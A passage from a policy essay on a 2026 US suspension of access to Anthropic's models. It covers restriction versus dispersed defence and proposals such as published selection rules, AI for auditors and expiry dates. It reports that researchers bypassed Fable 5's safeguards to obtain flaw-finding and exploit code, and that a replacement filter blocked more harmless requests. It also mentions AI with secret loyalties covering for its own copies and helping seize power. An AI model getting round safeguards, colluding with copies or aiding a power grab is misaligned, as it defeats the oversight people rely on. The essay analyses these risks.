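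The government never fully explained its reasons publicly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials worried more generally that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse these models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials had also expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company.

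Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the work with them. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

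These tests are persuasive about the Amazon report, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot of money at stake. They do not address the concern about partners with links to China, which is unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards.

Access came back after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. These commitments should make the next dispute less abrupt, but they also bring the company closer to the officials who decide which of its customers may use its models.

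Defenders abroad had to wait longest for access. The approved institutions listed in the annex to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June were all American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing its international Glasswing partners with the government. The European Commission said the next day that it still hoped to get Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

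The 19 days without the models were about a sixth of the four-month adaptation buffer of 2026. Defenders who could go back to an older model probably lost less. Greenberg Traurig noted that a company might not know which of its tools used Fable 5, because a sales or programming product can call the model in the background. A hospital that had never signed a contract with Anthropic could find that its vulnerability scanner had stopped working.

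Critics objected to how the government chose which companies could regain access. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Fatimah noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) that when access partly returned, it was still unclear which companies were on the list. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access risked undermining the president's AI strategy. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, said in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their own systems.

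### Does restriction concentrate power even more?

Supporters of preparation reply that a lasting ban would be worse because, as Toner argued, it would have to become more invasive every year. They say preparation spreads the work among state and local governments, companies and individuals, and nobody has to control them all.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a fuller argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and skips normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions an intervention meets, the stronger its justification should be. The June order fits all three fairly well. Officials acted before anybody had shown that the bypass led to an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its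 customers, and the executive branch alone made the decision.

Critics of restriction also fear that such powers grow. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would eventually have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control where researchers may travel. The critics ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. Historically, some government powers have been rolled back and others have lasted. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. But government surveillance expanded after terrorists began using dynamite, and that expansion was never reversed.

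Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments still prefer restriction because a president can order it alone. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not very good at. So resilience, the approach that concentrates the least power, is also the hardest for a weak government to carry out.

Their argument works well for patches, backups and training, but less well for early access. Glasswing could give some defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept everyone else out, so it was partly a restriction on access. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such restrictions may help for a short time. The longer the restrictions last, the more they resemble the arrangement that Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner all oppose.

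Buterin's case for dispersed defence adds that the people in charge may cause the disaster. In *d/acc* he points out that several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous and may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also thinks that a world where attack is easy invites somebody to pose as its protector and then stay in power permanently. He therefore wants defences that work even if the wrong people are in charge. Air filters and float switches do this, unlike a monitoring centre with access to every utility.

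### What dispersal costs

Distributing a dual-use tool widely also gives it to attackers. The dispute over open-weight models is largely about this, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains. Amodei objects that a developer cannot take back published weights or update their safeguards. Supporters of open weights see this loss of control as the main advantage, because no company can decide who uses the model. Sacks and other critics suspect the large companies of wanting safety rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

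Both sides are right about the facts. In June 2026, no official in Washington could have switched off an open-weight model running in a European hospital, and two months later nobody could take GLM-5.3 away from criminals.

The harm done by sharing a defensive tool widely depends on who can act on what it finds. Suppose a flaw scanner becomes free to everyone. Of 1,000 utilities, 50 have the staff to run it and install repairs, while 20 criminal groups can use it immediately. The 50 become safer, but the other 950 become easier to attack. The same release would do much less harm if a service first helped 900 of the 1,000 utilities install updates and disconnect exposed controllers.

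Kapoor and Narayanan give a more encouraging precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have searched for software flaws better than unaided people. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. The defenders who did well were mostly software companies with engineers, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

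Dispersing a tool does not require giving it to everyone. For the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, it may be enough for several independent institutions to have models as good as the president's or a company's. For example, parliament's auditors can have a powerful model without its weights being published online.

### Which safeguards would help?

Publishing the selection rules would take little effort and would answer Coleman's complaint. A company or government can publish its criteria, the number of applicants it refused and its reasons, and it can let refused applicants appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. It may have to keep some partners' names secret, because attackers would like to know who has the model. The rules could also reserve places for organisations that protect others. If 30 of the 150 places added in June had gone to services that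 each looked after 300 small water systems, they would have covered 9,000 systems, about 18% of the community water systems in the United States.

Using several suppliers protects an agency against one company's outage, price rise or change of policy, but it would not have protected a foreign government very well in June. On the day Washington partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whom the American government had approved. A European agency with contracts at both companies would still have depended on the same officials. Such an agency needs at least one model it can run without Washington's permission, probably an open-weight one, and practice in switching to it. A J Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere, which would benefit from such a policy, told Axios that governments plan to work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

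**AI for legislatures, courts and auditors** addresses the imbalance inside government that worries Vaintrob. Suppose an agency's AI makes a million decisions a year about whom to investigate, and an auditor's staff can read only 10,000 of them, or 1%. With their own model, the staff could screen every decision and read the suspicious ones. The auditor would need a legal right to the records and preferably a model from a different developer, since a model with a secret loyalty might overlook abuses by its own copies. This safeguard takes the longest to put in place because these institutions are as short of staff and money as the agencies they oversee.

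**Legal limits on use** are stronger than a supplier's refusal because they apply whichever company gets the contract. A law could allow a monitoring service to look for intruders in a utility's network, forbid it to pass customers' data to the police without a warrant, and make it delete records after 90 days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that developers and governments agree that AI systems must not help anybody seize power, and that outsiders test models for secret loyalties. Such rules matter more after the June memorandum, in which Trump told national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI they depend on. That prevents a supplier from arbitrarily cutting off soldiers' AI, but it also removes one way to stop illegal use. However, governments tend to exempt their armed forces and spies from legal limits, and the AI these groups use matters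 most to the argument about coups.

**Expiry dates** stop temporary arrangements from becoming permanent by neglect. If the June order had been set to lapse after 14 days unless a court reviewed the evidence and renewed it, then without renewal it would have ended on 26 June, and defenders abroad could have regained access about five days sooner. The gain would be much larger for a restriction that lasted years, as the encryption controls did. Exclusive access could expire as well. After GLM-5.3 came out in August, withholding Mythos Preview from small utilities did little to keep similar abilities from criminals, but municipal utilities could not apply until October. A company could promise to open each restricted model to any verified defender within a month of an open-weight model matching it.

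An expiry date on restricted access would not help with an internal model that its developer cannot control, because opening it to more people would only add to the danger. Inspectors would instead need a legal right to test the model on site, see what the company uses it for and report their findings to more than one branch of government.
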